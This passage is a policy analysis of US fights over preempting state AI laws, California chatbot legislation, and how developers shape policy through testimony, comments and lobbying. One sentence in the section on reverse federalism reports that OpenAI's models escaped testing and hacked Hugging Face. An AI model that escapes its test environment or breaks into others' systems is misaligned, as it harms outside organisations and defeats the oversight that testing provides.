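In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from "overly burdensome state laws" and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in the states and noted that preemption could eliminate them instantly.

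The House then put a ten-year moratorium into its budget bill. Haykel (2025) analyzed the wording in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to adopt, laws that applied to technology in general and, in the House version, provisions carrying criminal penalties. The ban would have covered AI-specific requirements on design, documentation, civil liability and taxes, which include most of the policies proposed for frontier developers.

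The ban also covered much more than frontier models. Haykel judged that it would probably void an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring and a Utah law on telling consumers when they are dealing with AI. He thought it might also void part of a Texas privacy law that lets people opt out of automated profiling, but that California's rules for its own agencies' use of AI would probably survive.

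Senate rules forbid "extraneous matters" in budget bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee instead proposed withholding federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. The full Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, on a motion by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The Cato Institute quotes her warning that the provision could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass federal protections for children and privacy before it blocked state laws. The margin probably overstates the opposition, since senators who liked the idea had little reason to stay on the losing side.

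Developers disagreed about the moratorium. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, wrote on LinkedIn that proposals like it showed "how seriously Congress is taking this issue". He said OpenAI supported a strong national approach and would take direction from Congress on how to achieve it. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) reads the post as strongly suggesting that the company favoured the moratorium, though Lehane did not quite endorse it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it in a *New York Times* article that June, calling it too blunt and asking for a federal transparency standard instead.

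### The order of December 2025

Within weeks of the vote, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended keeping federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, although it also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws". On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Commerce Department to identify onerous state AI laws and make some broadband money unavailable to states that had them. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a legislative proposal for a national rule that would leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

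An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had just declined to pass the statute that would most obviously have created such a conflict. The order mainly made it riskier for a state to pass an AI law, since the state could now face a lawsuit and lose funding.

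New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month anyway, and Illinois enacted its audit law the following July. Both states can afford to fight in court. A small rural state that needs the broadband money more might have shelved a bill without saying why, which would be an anticipated reaction to the federal government rather than to a developer. Researchers could check whether the number of AI bills fell more after the order in the states with the most broadband money at stake than in other states.

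### What Congress offered in return

The moratorium offered the states' defenders nothing in exchange for their power. Later proposals offered more.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What Congress would provide |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific rules, for ten years | Nothing |
| Senate version, 2025 | Broadband money, if they regulated AI | Nothing |
| White House talks, June 2026 | Some AI laws | Child online safety legislation |
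| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws aimed at model development, for three years | Disclosure and audits |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models |

The White House talks offered roughly what Blackburn had said was missing in 2025. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported on 12 June that the negotiators had no agreement or bill text. States also investigate companies in addition to passing laws, and a coalition of them subpoenaed OpenAI the same day.

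The Senate draft went furthest in regulating developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a legal duty of care. Preemption on those terms could leave developers with stricter rules than any state had imposed, so it need not mean deregulation, though some critics treat every preemption clause that way. The 2025 moratorium contained no national standard, although some supporters describe it as a step towards one.

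OpenAI's position changed over the same period. In July 2026, Lehane called the Obernolte–Trahan work "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. By September he was asking for mandatory national requirements, whereas eighteen months earlier the company had asked for a voluntary partnership. Anthropic still supported preemption only if the federal standard was very strong. In September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. By early December, Congress had enacted no general preemption of state AI law.

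### Reverse federalism

While Congress argued, OpenAI turned to the states. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) uses the term "reverse federalism" for states passing laws "that mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard, which Congress could then write into federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed this for the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

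Lehane lists the parts that states should copy: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He acknowledges that sponsors often add other provisions to win votes, but warns that without discipline this will lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork. He also thinks states should stay out of highly technical reviews and decisions about national security.

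If legislators accept this argument, reverse federalism could narrow their choices even without a federal ban. A state senator who wants strict liability for developers would have to defend the idea and explain why her state should differ from the others. Unlike federal preemption, though, the argument would not bind her.

The list has already grown once, when Lehane added independent audits after Illinois had enacted them. In the September essay *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place" and endorses four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. He says OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI's capabilities.

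OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the company's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It wanted developers to promptly notify any organisation whose security a model broke through during development or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed, while Lehane lists it among the laws OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2025 asking for other ways to comply, which is hard to reconcile with early support.

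OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state-level AI laws. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that super PACs backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have spent heavily to support a national framework that would override state rules.

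Stan argues that the two efforts fit together because both depend on "who holds the pen". A company that helps write the matching state laws has less to fear from them, and a federal override would protect it from states that refuse to adopt them. More innocent explanations are also possible. Brockman gave the money personally, while OpenAI was still arguing against state regulation, and the company may have changed its position since then.

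The super PAC's targets are a better guide to its aims than its slogans. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Nathan Calvin of Encode complained of attacks on "politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". If the super PAC stops campaigning against a law's sponsors once OpenAI supports the law, the explanation that OpenAI changed its mind looks stronger. If it continues, state legislators have reason to believe that they can lose an election for sponsoring even a law OpenAI endorses.

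How much reverse federalism narrows the options depends largely on whether Congress turns the shared state rules into a floor or a ceiling. A floor would still let states experiment with licensing or liability, while a ceiling would hold the other 47 states to the limit set by the first three. Lehane writes that state and federal efforts should reinforce each other, but he wants states to continue as "laboratories of democracy" in areas "beyond frontier safety", which points towards a ceiling for frontier models.

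### Two ballot measures on children and chatbots

Californians can bypass their legislature by collecting enough signatures to put a proposed law to a public vote. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harming them. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind the bill, responded with a ballot measure. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* found that the measure took much of its language from the vetoed bill and in places went further.

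OpenAI filed a rival ballot measure in December. CalMatters (2026) reports that the measure largely repeated a law Newsom had already signed, which requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to AI. According to Ballotpedia (2025), each measure had a clause that could void other AI safety measures on the same ballot if it received more "yes" votes than they did.

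The two rules interact in a way that can defeat a majority. Suppose 100 people vote on a strong measure and a weak one.

| Voters | Strong measure | Weak measure | Preferred measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | No | Strong |
| 35 | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| 30 | No | Yes | Weak |
| 15 | No | No | Weak, if one must pass |

The strong measure passes 55 to 45 if it is the only one on the ballot. If the weak measure is there too, both pass, but the weak one gets 65 votes and cancels the strong one, even though 55 of the 100 voters prefer the strong one. Voters can accept or reject each measure, but they can't indicate which they prefer. The 35 who voted for both could defeat the weak measure by voting against it, but they would risk getting nothing if the strong one narrowly failed.

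A rival measure can also help voters. If the strong measure would get only 45 votes, a weaker alternative gives the majority something it is willing to support. OpenAI's measure offered little such benefit because most of it was already law. Critics told CalMatters that the company had designed it to thwart stronger protections.

The clauses might also have affected other proposals. CalMatters describes a separate initiative to create a state commission that could slow or stop the development of AI models it suspected of posing a catastrophic risk. If a court had read "AI safety" broadly, a vote for a children's chatbot measure could have helped cancel that initiative.

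### The merger and Adam's Law

Voters never had to choose between OpenAI's measure and Common Sense Media's. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent audits and stop advertising to children, with the attorney general enforcing the rules. The joint measure went much further than OpenAI's version, but it dropped Common Sense's original ban on student smartphones in schools and its bar on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation.

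Other child safety groups objected that Common Sense had negotiated alone. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy said campaigners usually file a very strong measure and use it to bargain with the legislature. He and others thought the joint measure would shield companies from lawsuits over children's mental health because it defined "severe harms" too narrowly. EPIC, a privacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure (EPIC 2026).

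Bennett also feared that the measure would be very hard to change, since amending it would require a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the existing chatbot law, made a similar objection. CalMatters described the measure as a constitutional amendment, but the text of the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) amends the state's Business and Professions Code, and LAist reports a requirement of 546,651 signatures, the lower threshold for ordinary statutes. Even for a statute, a two-thirds rule would have let a minority of legislators block stronger protections.

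The sponsors put the measure on hold in February and turned to the legislature. Padilla and two Assembly members, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, wrote SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. The bill passed on 31 August. Sam Altman had tried to speak to Newsom about it the week before, according to *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026). Newsom signed the bill, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September.

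The law requires parental controls, independent audits and time limits for minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that chatbot operators must alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm. Companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including romantic roleplay and emotional manipulation that isolates children from their families. These categories cover some of the psychological harm that critics thought the joint measure left out.

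Developers still influenced the text. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the negotiations. Anthropic won an exemption on the grounds that it does not allow users under 18.

Newsom vetoed a bill that OpenAI opposed, then eleven months later signed one it supported. The threat of a public vote may have pushed all sides to negotiate, but families were also suing OpenAI over teenagers' deaths, and the new bill differed from the one he had vetoed. The ballot measures may even have widened the range of bills that could pass. If voters had approved the joint measure, it would have locked in a narrower version.

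### The case for one national rule

Much of the argument about state laws concerns compliance costs. Haykel, who opposed the 2025 moratorium, accepts that preemption could spare small companies the expense of following many different laws. Counting pending bills greatly overstates that expense, however, since states adopted only about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the Cato Institute.

The cost to frontier developers depends on how much the laws conflict. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours to comply with New York's law also meets California's 15-day deadline, so differences in strictness are cheaper to handle than incompatible definitions. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer predicted that state frontier laws would create a patchwork if they diverged and could form the basis of a common standard if they converged. So far they have converged around transparency,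 as AEI found. Lehane's concern about start-ups is weaker here, because California's heavier duties apply only to large developers. It applies better to state laws on hiring or privacy, which can cover much smaller firms.

Congress has a stronger reason to act when states' decisions about AI affect people in other states. A California law may change which model Texans get, although Texans cannot vote for California's legislators. But a cyberattack by an unsafe model can also cross state lines, and a state that pays to prevent one protects people in other states who don't share the expense. States may therefore do too little as well as too much. The concern that one state will burden the others supports a federal ceiling on how strict state laws can be, while the concern that states will do too little supports a federal floor that states can exceed.

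Lehane's argument about expertise is strongest for model testing, which may require classified information and close cooperation with developers. It is weaker for disclosure, because a state needs little technical skill to check whether a company has published a report. The Illinois audits, due from 2028, will give some evidence of how well a state can supervise more demanding work.

### What the states would lose

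Letting states try different rules can give researchers some evidence about which ones work. They could compare New York's quick incident reports with California's slower ones to see whether faster reports are less accurate. The evidence is limited because a developer that changes its model to satisfy one state usually changes it for everyone, which leaves no unaffected state to compare. The clearest benefit so far has been political, because the Illinois audit requirement gave Congress a working text to copy.

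States are also a fallback if Congress fails to act or passes a weak rule and never returns to it. Researchers can partly test how likely Congress is to return to a rule by checking how quickly it updated its rules in other fields after overriding the states. They can also measure compliance costs and count conflicting duties. They cannot measure how much a state's voters should be able to decide, and some of the national security evidence will stay secret.

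An expiry date would reduce the risk. The Obernolte–Trahan draft set a three-year limit, after which states would have regained their power over model development unless Congress voted to extend the ban. Companies that wanted to keep a single national rule would have had to go back to Congress and bargain for an extension.

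## Testimony and written comments: who informs officials

Before Congress or a state writes rules for frontier AI, officials have to find out what the models can do and which rules would work. They learn much of this from witnesses at hearings and from written comments, most of which are public.

The information officials receive can narrow the options even when all of it is true and nobody argues against any option. Suppose a legislative aide is deciding whether to require developers to get a licence, undergo an audit or publish a safety plan. Engineers from three developers tell her how long a safety plan takes to write, what it costs and what it should contain. Nobody tells her how many inspectors a licensing office would need or how long they would take to review a model. She knows enough to draft a safety plan requirement but not a licensing requirement, so she drops licensing as impractical.

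### Information capture and honest brokers

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner used "information capture" to mean the excessive use of information to gain control over an agency's decisions. A federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone and has to consider them before issuing the final version. Wagner argues that Congress and the courts failed to require any filtering of submissions, and that the incentives encourage people to send too much. For instance, a company that leaves a point out of its comments may be unable to raise it in court later. A large company can afford to submit hundreds of pages of technical material, which a small advocacy group may not have the staff to read, let alone answer. The agency's own staff end up working on the questions the company raised.

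In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasted issue advocates, who narrow the options by offering evidence for a particular policy, with honest brokers, who set out a wider range and leave the choice to officials. A third group, science arbiters, answer factual questions. If officials asked how to control dangerous models, an issue advocate might explain why audits work. An honest broker would compare audits with licences, liability and doing nothing, while a science arbiter might report how often evaluators miss a dangerous ability.

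Issue advocates are not necessarily dishonest. A committee that hears from several with different aims may end up with as many options as one honest broker would have given it, but it hears fewer options when most of the advocates want the same thing.

### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Eight of them appear in the paper's appendix simply as "tech industry", including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Three more combined industry with research, and two had left the industry. The rest were mainly academics and representatives of the news media. No trade union was on the list, so nobody spoke for organised workers about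 job losses. (The paper's text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, which does not match its own appendix.)

Leach used thematic analysis, marking passages in a text and grouping them by subject. Each passage contained one statement, usually about three lines long. Leach guided the coding with Lukes's idea that power can shape what people believe to be in their interests, and found three assumptions that company witnesses and senators shared.

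The most common promise was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but added that current systems could not. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Without Altman's qualification, any rule that slows development seems to lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

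Witnesses and senators also treated the development of AI as inevitable. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," at a hearing where two of the three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for one. His reason was that companies were in a gold rush. He did not say whether a pause would be a good idea.

The remaining assumption, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies build American values into their models and need light regulation to stay ahead. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach". A licensing system starts to look foreign as well as strict to people who accept this assumption.

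Leach presents senators as taking up ideas that industry had laid out for them, but the order of the quotations does not always fit. Senator Cory Booker compared AI to a genie that nobody could put back in its bottle at the first hearing, and William Dally of Nvidia made the same comparison at the third. Senator Chris Coons also contrasted Chinese and American values at the first hearing, before Gupta testified at the fifth. The senators could have heard these ideas from companies elsewhere, or the ideas could already have been common in Washington. Senators also decide whom to invite, so the witness list partly reflects what they wanted to hear.

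The hearings also included proposals for strong measures. At the first one, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models, while Christina Montgomery of IBM asked senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a legislative framework that included licensing. Congress did not enact it.

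Leach's study shows which assumptions people voiced without challenge and quotes examples of each. Showing that testimony caused senators to hold these assumptions would require comparing what the same senators said before and after the testimony, ideally alongside colleagues who did not attend.

### Evidence in 2,664 comments

If companies practise information capture, their comments should contain more evidence than other commenters' do. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026). They searched federal records for dockets (the public files on proposed rules and requests for information) and kept 40, issued by ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response.

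These dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and also removed form letters and supplementary attachments. That left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses.

To find the citations, four people first marked up six comments and checked that they agreed. They then marked up 101 more, which gave them 4,813 passages for testing a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. Its F1 score for citations, which combines the share of real citations it found with the share of its finds that were correct, was between 0.81 and 0.86. The researchers sorted 26,540 citations from all the comments into websites, research articles, government resources and legal sources, and more than half were websites.

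Longer comments naturally cite more, so Tran and colleagues used a regression that compares comments of equal length. It also allows for the fact that some organisations and some dockets attract more citations than others. For a typical organisation and docket, the result is

expected citations = exp(1.389 + *t* + 1.261 × ln(*L*/*L*₀)),

where *L* is the comment's length in words, *L*₀ is the typical length and *t* depends on who wrote it. For a business *t* is 0, so a business comment of typical length has about exp(1.389), or 4.0, citations. For a civil society organisation *t* is 0.842, which gives 9.3.

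| Commenter | Expected citations at typical length | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.67 | 1.13* | 3.33 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84* |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
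| University | 9.6 | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.19* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from business.

At equal length, civil society comments had about 2.3 times as many citations as business comments, and university comments had about 2.4 times as many. This counts against the idea that firms overwhelm regulators with evidence in their comments. The margins of error are fairly wide (1.8 to 3.0 for civil society and 1.7 to 3.3 for universities), but even the low ends are well above 1.

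Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case. A study that looked only at developers' own comments would miss the legal arguments their associations make.

The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as the food industry had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters, only ten of them businesses, accounted for 55 percent of self-citations. The researchers write that business commenters most often refer to their own research, but their own table shows that self-citations made up 40 percent of the research universities cited, compared with 16 percent for businesses. Notably, 64 percent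 of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, though this figure is based on only 117 citations.

The main result has two limitations. First, Wagner's theory concerns the total amount of information, but the regression holds length constant. Under the regression's formula, a business comment about twice as long as a civil society comment would have as many citations. Second, citations are only one kind of information. When a developer describes how its unreleased model behaved in a test, there may be nothing to cite, so a company can have a great advantage in knowledge and still cite few sources. Officials may also have no way to check the developer's description.

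Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates. Their data cannot support those labels, because they did not record which options the comments endorsed. An advocacy group could cite thirty sources in favour of a single policy, while a company could compare five policies and cite nothing. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they treat citations as an indicator of a comment's capacity to widen or narrow the evidence, and that they do not know how the citations affected regulators.

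Research on that effect in other subjects has produced mixed results. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they are rejecting so that they can defend the rule in court.

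### Who got what in the AI Action Plan

The best-documented consultation on American AI policy began in February 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 responses and published the plan in July. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to classify all of the responses and read 45 of them closely. Only 16 of the total came from large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Another 249 came from smaller technology companies and their investors.

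The remaining 9,318 fell under "civil society", a label that also covered private individuals, trade associations and non-technology companies such as JPMorgan Chase, so the counts are of little use for comparing advocacy groups with industry. The model also discarded 485 comments as unserious or too vague, including one that called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future. That comment offers little policy content, but leaving out comments like it makes the public look a little more receptive to AI than it was.

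In the close reading, the companies agreed that America should lead in AI but disagreed about most of the ways to achieve this. Meta opposed export controls on open models, whose weights anyone can download, while Anthropic wanted restrictions on certain model weights. Anthropic also wanted to require developers to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks.

The paper by Carvão and colleagues came out a month before the plan, so it shows only what companies requested. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh at Georgetown University, compares the requests with the plan. Analysts at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, did the same for comments from 755 organisations. The table draws on all three sources.

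| Request | Developers asking | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Yes |
| Federal support for testing models | Anthropic, Amazon | Yes |
| Required testing for national security risks | Anthropic | No |
| Support for open models | Meta, IBM | Yes |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon | Partly: agencies should limit some funding to states with burdensome rules |
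| Looser export controls | Google, OpenAI, Meta | No: tighter enforcement |
| Copyright exceptions for training | OpenAI, Google | Not mentioned |

Some of the matches are very specific. OpenAI had asked for new exemptions from environmental review, and Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act. The plan includes both. Dinesh concludes that the government took these ideas from the companies' comments. That may well be right, though both are standard tools of American environmental law that a government lawyer could have suggested.

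Dinesh's more general argument is weaker. He reasons that the similarities cannot be a coincidence because agencies have a legal duty to consider comments. But that duty applies when an agency makes a binding rule, and the plan, as IAPP points out, is only advisory. He also credits Meta with the section on open models, saying that no other leading company had discussed them, but OpenAI said in its response that the country needed both open and closed models.

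The administration had its own aims before anyone commented. In January 2025, President Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), published two days before the comment deadline, officials had made clear that beating China was a major priority and were already dismantling or reshaping Biden's safety policies. Faster permits fit those aims, so the companies may have affected the choice of legal tools more than the direction of policy. IAPP found that few commenters had requested some other parts of the plan, such as the campaign against "woke AI", and that others, such as those on chip manufacturing and export controls, went further than the comments did.

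A request that goes against an administration's known preferences is a better test of influence. Anthropic's request for federal testing of models comes closest. Although officials were cutting back safety policy, the plan gave federal bodies the job of evaluating advanced models for national security risks, much as Anthropic had asked. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the recommendations "reflect Anthropic's response". But both sides had reasons to advertise their agreement, and security officials had their own reasons to want the tests. The plan also did less than Anthropic had proposed. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* noted that companies remained under no obligation to evaluate their models.

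According to Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the administration seemed ready to give the big developers nearly everything they had asked for except on copyright. That overlooks the administration's refusal to require testing and the plan's section on export controls. On export controls, though, Google and OpenAI got part of what they wanted outside the plan when the Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the Biden-era rule they had wanted to change.

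IAPP reports that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded were worried about companies training models on copyrighted work. Many sent near-identical letters. An animator and a small-business owner, for example, used the same paragraphs about losing their livelihoods. The plan did not mention copyright, although Trump said in his speech launching it that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. It also left out federal privacy legislation and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, which many organisations had requested. All of these options clearly had supporters. It is much less clear whether developers caused the omissions, since developers did not get the copyright exceptions they wanted either, and IAPP thinks the White House was avoiding legislative fights.

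The way a government asks for comments also affects who replies. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared consultations in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied with outreach, design and public concerns. It found that individuals sent 36 percent of the responses in Australia and firms about 24 percent. California's expert group on frontier AI received a more even mix of responses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records more than 60 submissions on its draft, with academia, industry and civil society each providing at least a quarter, so no sector provided more than half. The group still emphasized transparency most, so a mild recommendation does not by itself show that industry dominated the consultation.

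### What officials hear in private

Written comments show what companies are willing to say in public. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, Mark Brakel complained that the companies' lobbying in Washington did not match their public statements about safety. Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. Outsiders can do little to check his claim because they cannot attend the lobbying meetings.

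Private access also comes before public comment. By the time an agency publishes a proposed rule, it has often made the main choices, and it uses the comments largely to build a record for the courts. Before then, an official can privately ask a developer whether it could accept a licensing system. If the developer says it would have to delay its next model by a year, the official may leave licensing out of the draft, and the public could then comment without knowing it had been an option.

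An official who watches a demonstration of a model breaking into a computer system will probably remember it better than a report on the same test. Demonstrations can widen the options officials consider, as when news of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do prompted Representative Trahan to work on a federal bill. But the developer chooses the model, the task and the timing, and an official without technical staff cannot easily tell whether the result was typical. A developer could also show a safeguard working and leave out the attempts in which it failed.

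Testing agreements make this contact routine. Anthropic's response to the Action Plan proposed that the government agree with developers on national security evaluations, with help from the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. These evaluations give officials knowledge they could not get from public sources and make them less dependent on a company's own account. The officials who know most about frontier models therefore learn much of what they know alongside the companies they may later have to regulate.

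Researchers can seldom reconstruct any of this. Freedom of information law does not cover Congress, and agencies can withhold classified material and trade secrets. An official's calendar may show that a meeting took place, but not which options came up. Some researchers have instead interviewed policy experts and coded news reports. Even in a frank interview, an official who lost interest in licensing after a briefing may remember having thought it impractical all along.

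## Lobbying and election money in the public record

Developers' private meetings with officials leave one routine record, the lobbying disclosure. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must report what it spends on federal lobbying each quarter, once the cost passes $16,000. Election law also requires disclosure of who gave money to political committees and which races those committees spent it on. Researchers can use both records to follow money, but will find very little in either about which policy options came up in a meeting.

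### A quarterly filing, field by field

Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1,560,000 on lobbying from January to March in its 20 April filing. The filing gives a single total because the law requires only a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic used the form's Method A, which counts only activities that the Lobbying Disclosure Act defines as lobbying.

For the general subject codes, Anthropic chose computer industry, science and technology, and defence. It gave identical lists of specific issues under the first two. The lists include three numbered bills, on children's online safety, export controls and a commission to study the future economy, as well as the yearly defence and budget bills and a Commerce Department rule on AI exports. The entry closest to frontier regulation, "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", has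 no bill number and would cover lobbying for or against a licensing law, or lobbying to abolish state AI laws.

Anthropic listed the House, the Senate and the White House Office as the bodies it contacted, but gave no committee, member or date. It named seven lobbyists, three of them new. All three had worked in government: Anthony Cimino for the House Financial Services Committee, Benjamin Merkel as a White House liaison to the Senate, and Justin Maturo as deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026, the month the quarter began.

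Anthropic's next filing, a *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Cimino signed on 20 July, is much longer. The amount in the table comes from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Field | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| Subject codes | 3 | 7, adding health, consumer safety, energy and labour |
| Numbered bills | 3 | 12 |
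| Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House | The same, plus Commerce and Treasury |
| Lobbyists | 7 | 7 |

The twelve bills deal mostly with military AI, chips, jobs and children. In the same three months, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft national AI law and Anthropic published its own framework for such a law, but neither appears by name in the filing. A discussion draft has no bill number, so a company can lobby on it for months under a general heading.

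Anthropic still discloses more than the law seems to get other companies to disclose. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in lobbying and names no bill. Its longest description of the issues is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The Act calls for bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves much to the filer's discretion. President Trump signed his order against state AI laws in that quarter, but OpenAI's filing doesn't show whether the company lobbied for it, against it or not at all.

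### What the law leaves out

The form has no field for the company's position or for a copy of any text it provided. Even with carefully completed forms, Anthropic's draft bill would not have become public if it had not leaked.

The Act also defines lobbying narrowly. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact with officials and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who spends two days in meetings in Washington will usually not meet this threshold. Testimony, comments on proposed rules, speeches and published articles do not count as lobbying contacts. Neither does written information that an official has specifically requested, so a company could argue that a draft bill does not count if an official's office asked for it.

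A company using Method A can leave out the cost of urging the public to write to Congress. Other companies may use a method based on the tax code, which counts some of that spending and some state lobbying, so two companies' totals are not always comparable. Neither method normally counts grants to think tanks and universities. A developer could fund a year of research into why licensing is unworkable without reporting the expense, provided its lobbyists did not commission the research for their own use.

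California and the European Union collect different information.

| | US federal | California | EU Transparency Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Quarterly | Quarterly | Yearly |
| Amount | Estimated total | Total, with payments to lobbying firms | A range |
| Laws and rules | Bill numbers where practicable | Bill numbers and agency actions | Main EU proposals followed |
| Meetings | Name of the body only | No list of meetings | Institutions publish many senior officials' meetings |
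| Public campaigns | Left out under Method A | Included | Included |
| Side taken | No | No | No |

The European approach of publishing officials' meetings is the most useful for studying the early stages of policy. Anyone could find out, for example, that a developer met the officials drafting the Code of Practice six times before the first draft and an advocacy group met them once. But the entry for a meeting usually gives only a short description of the subject.

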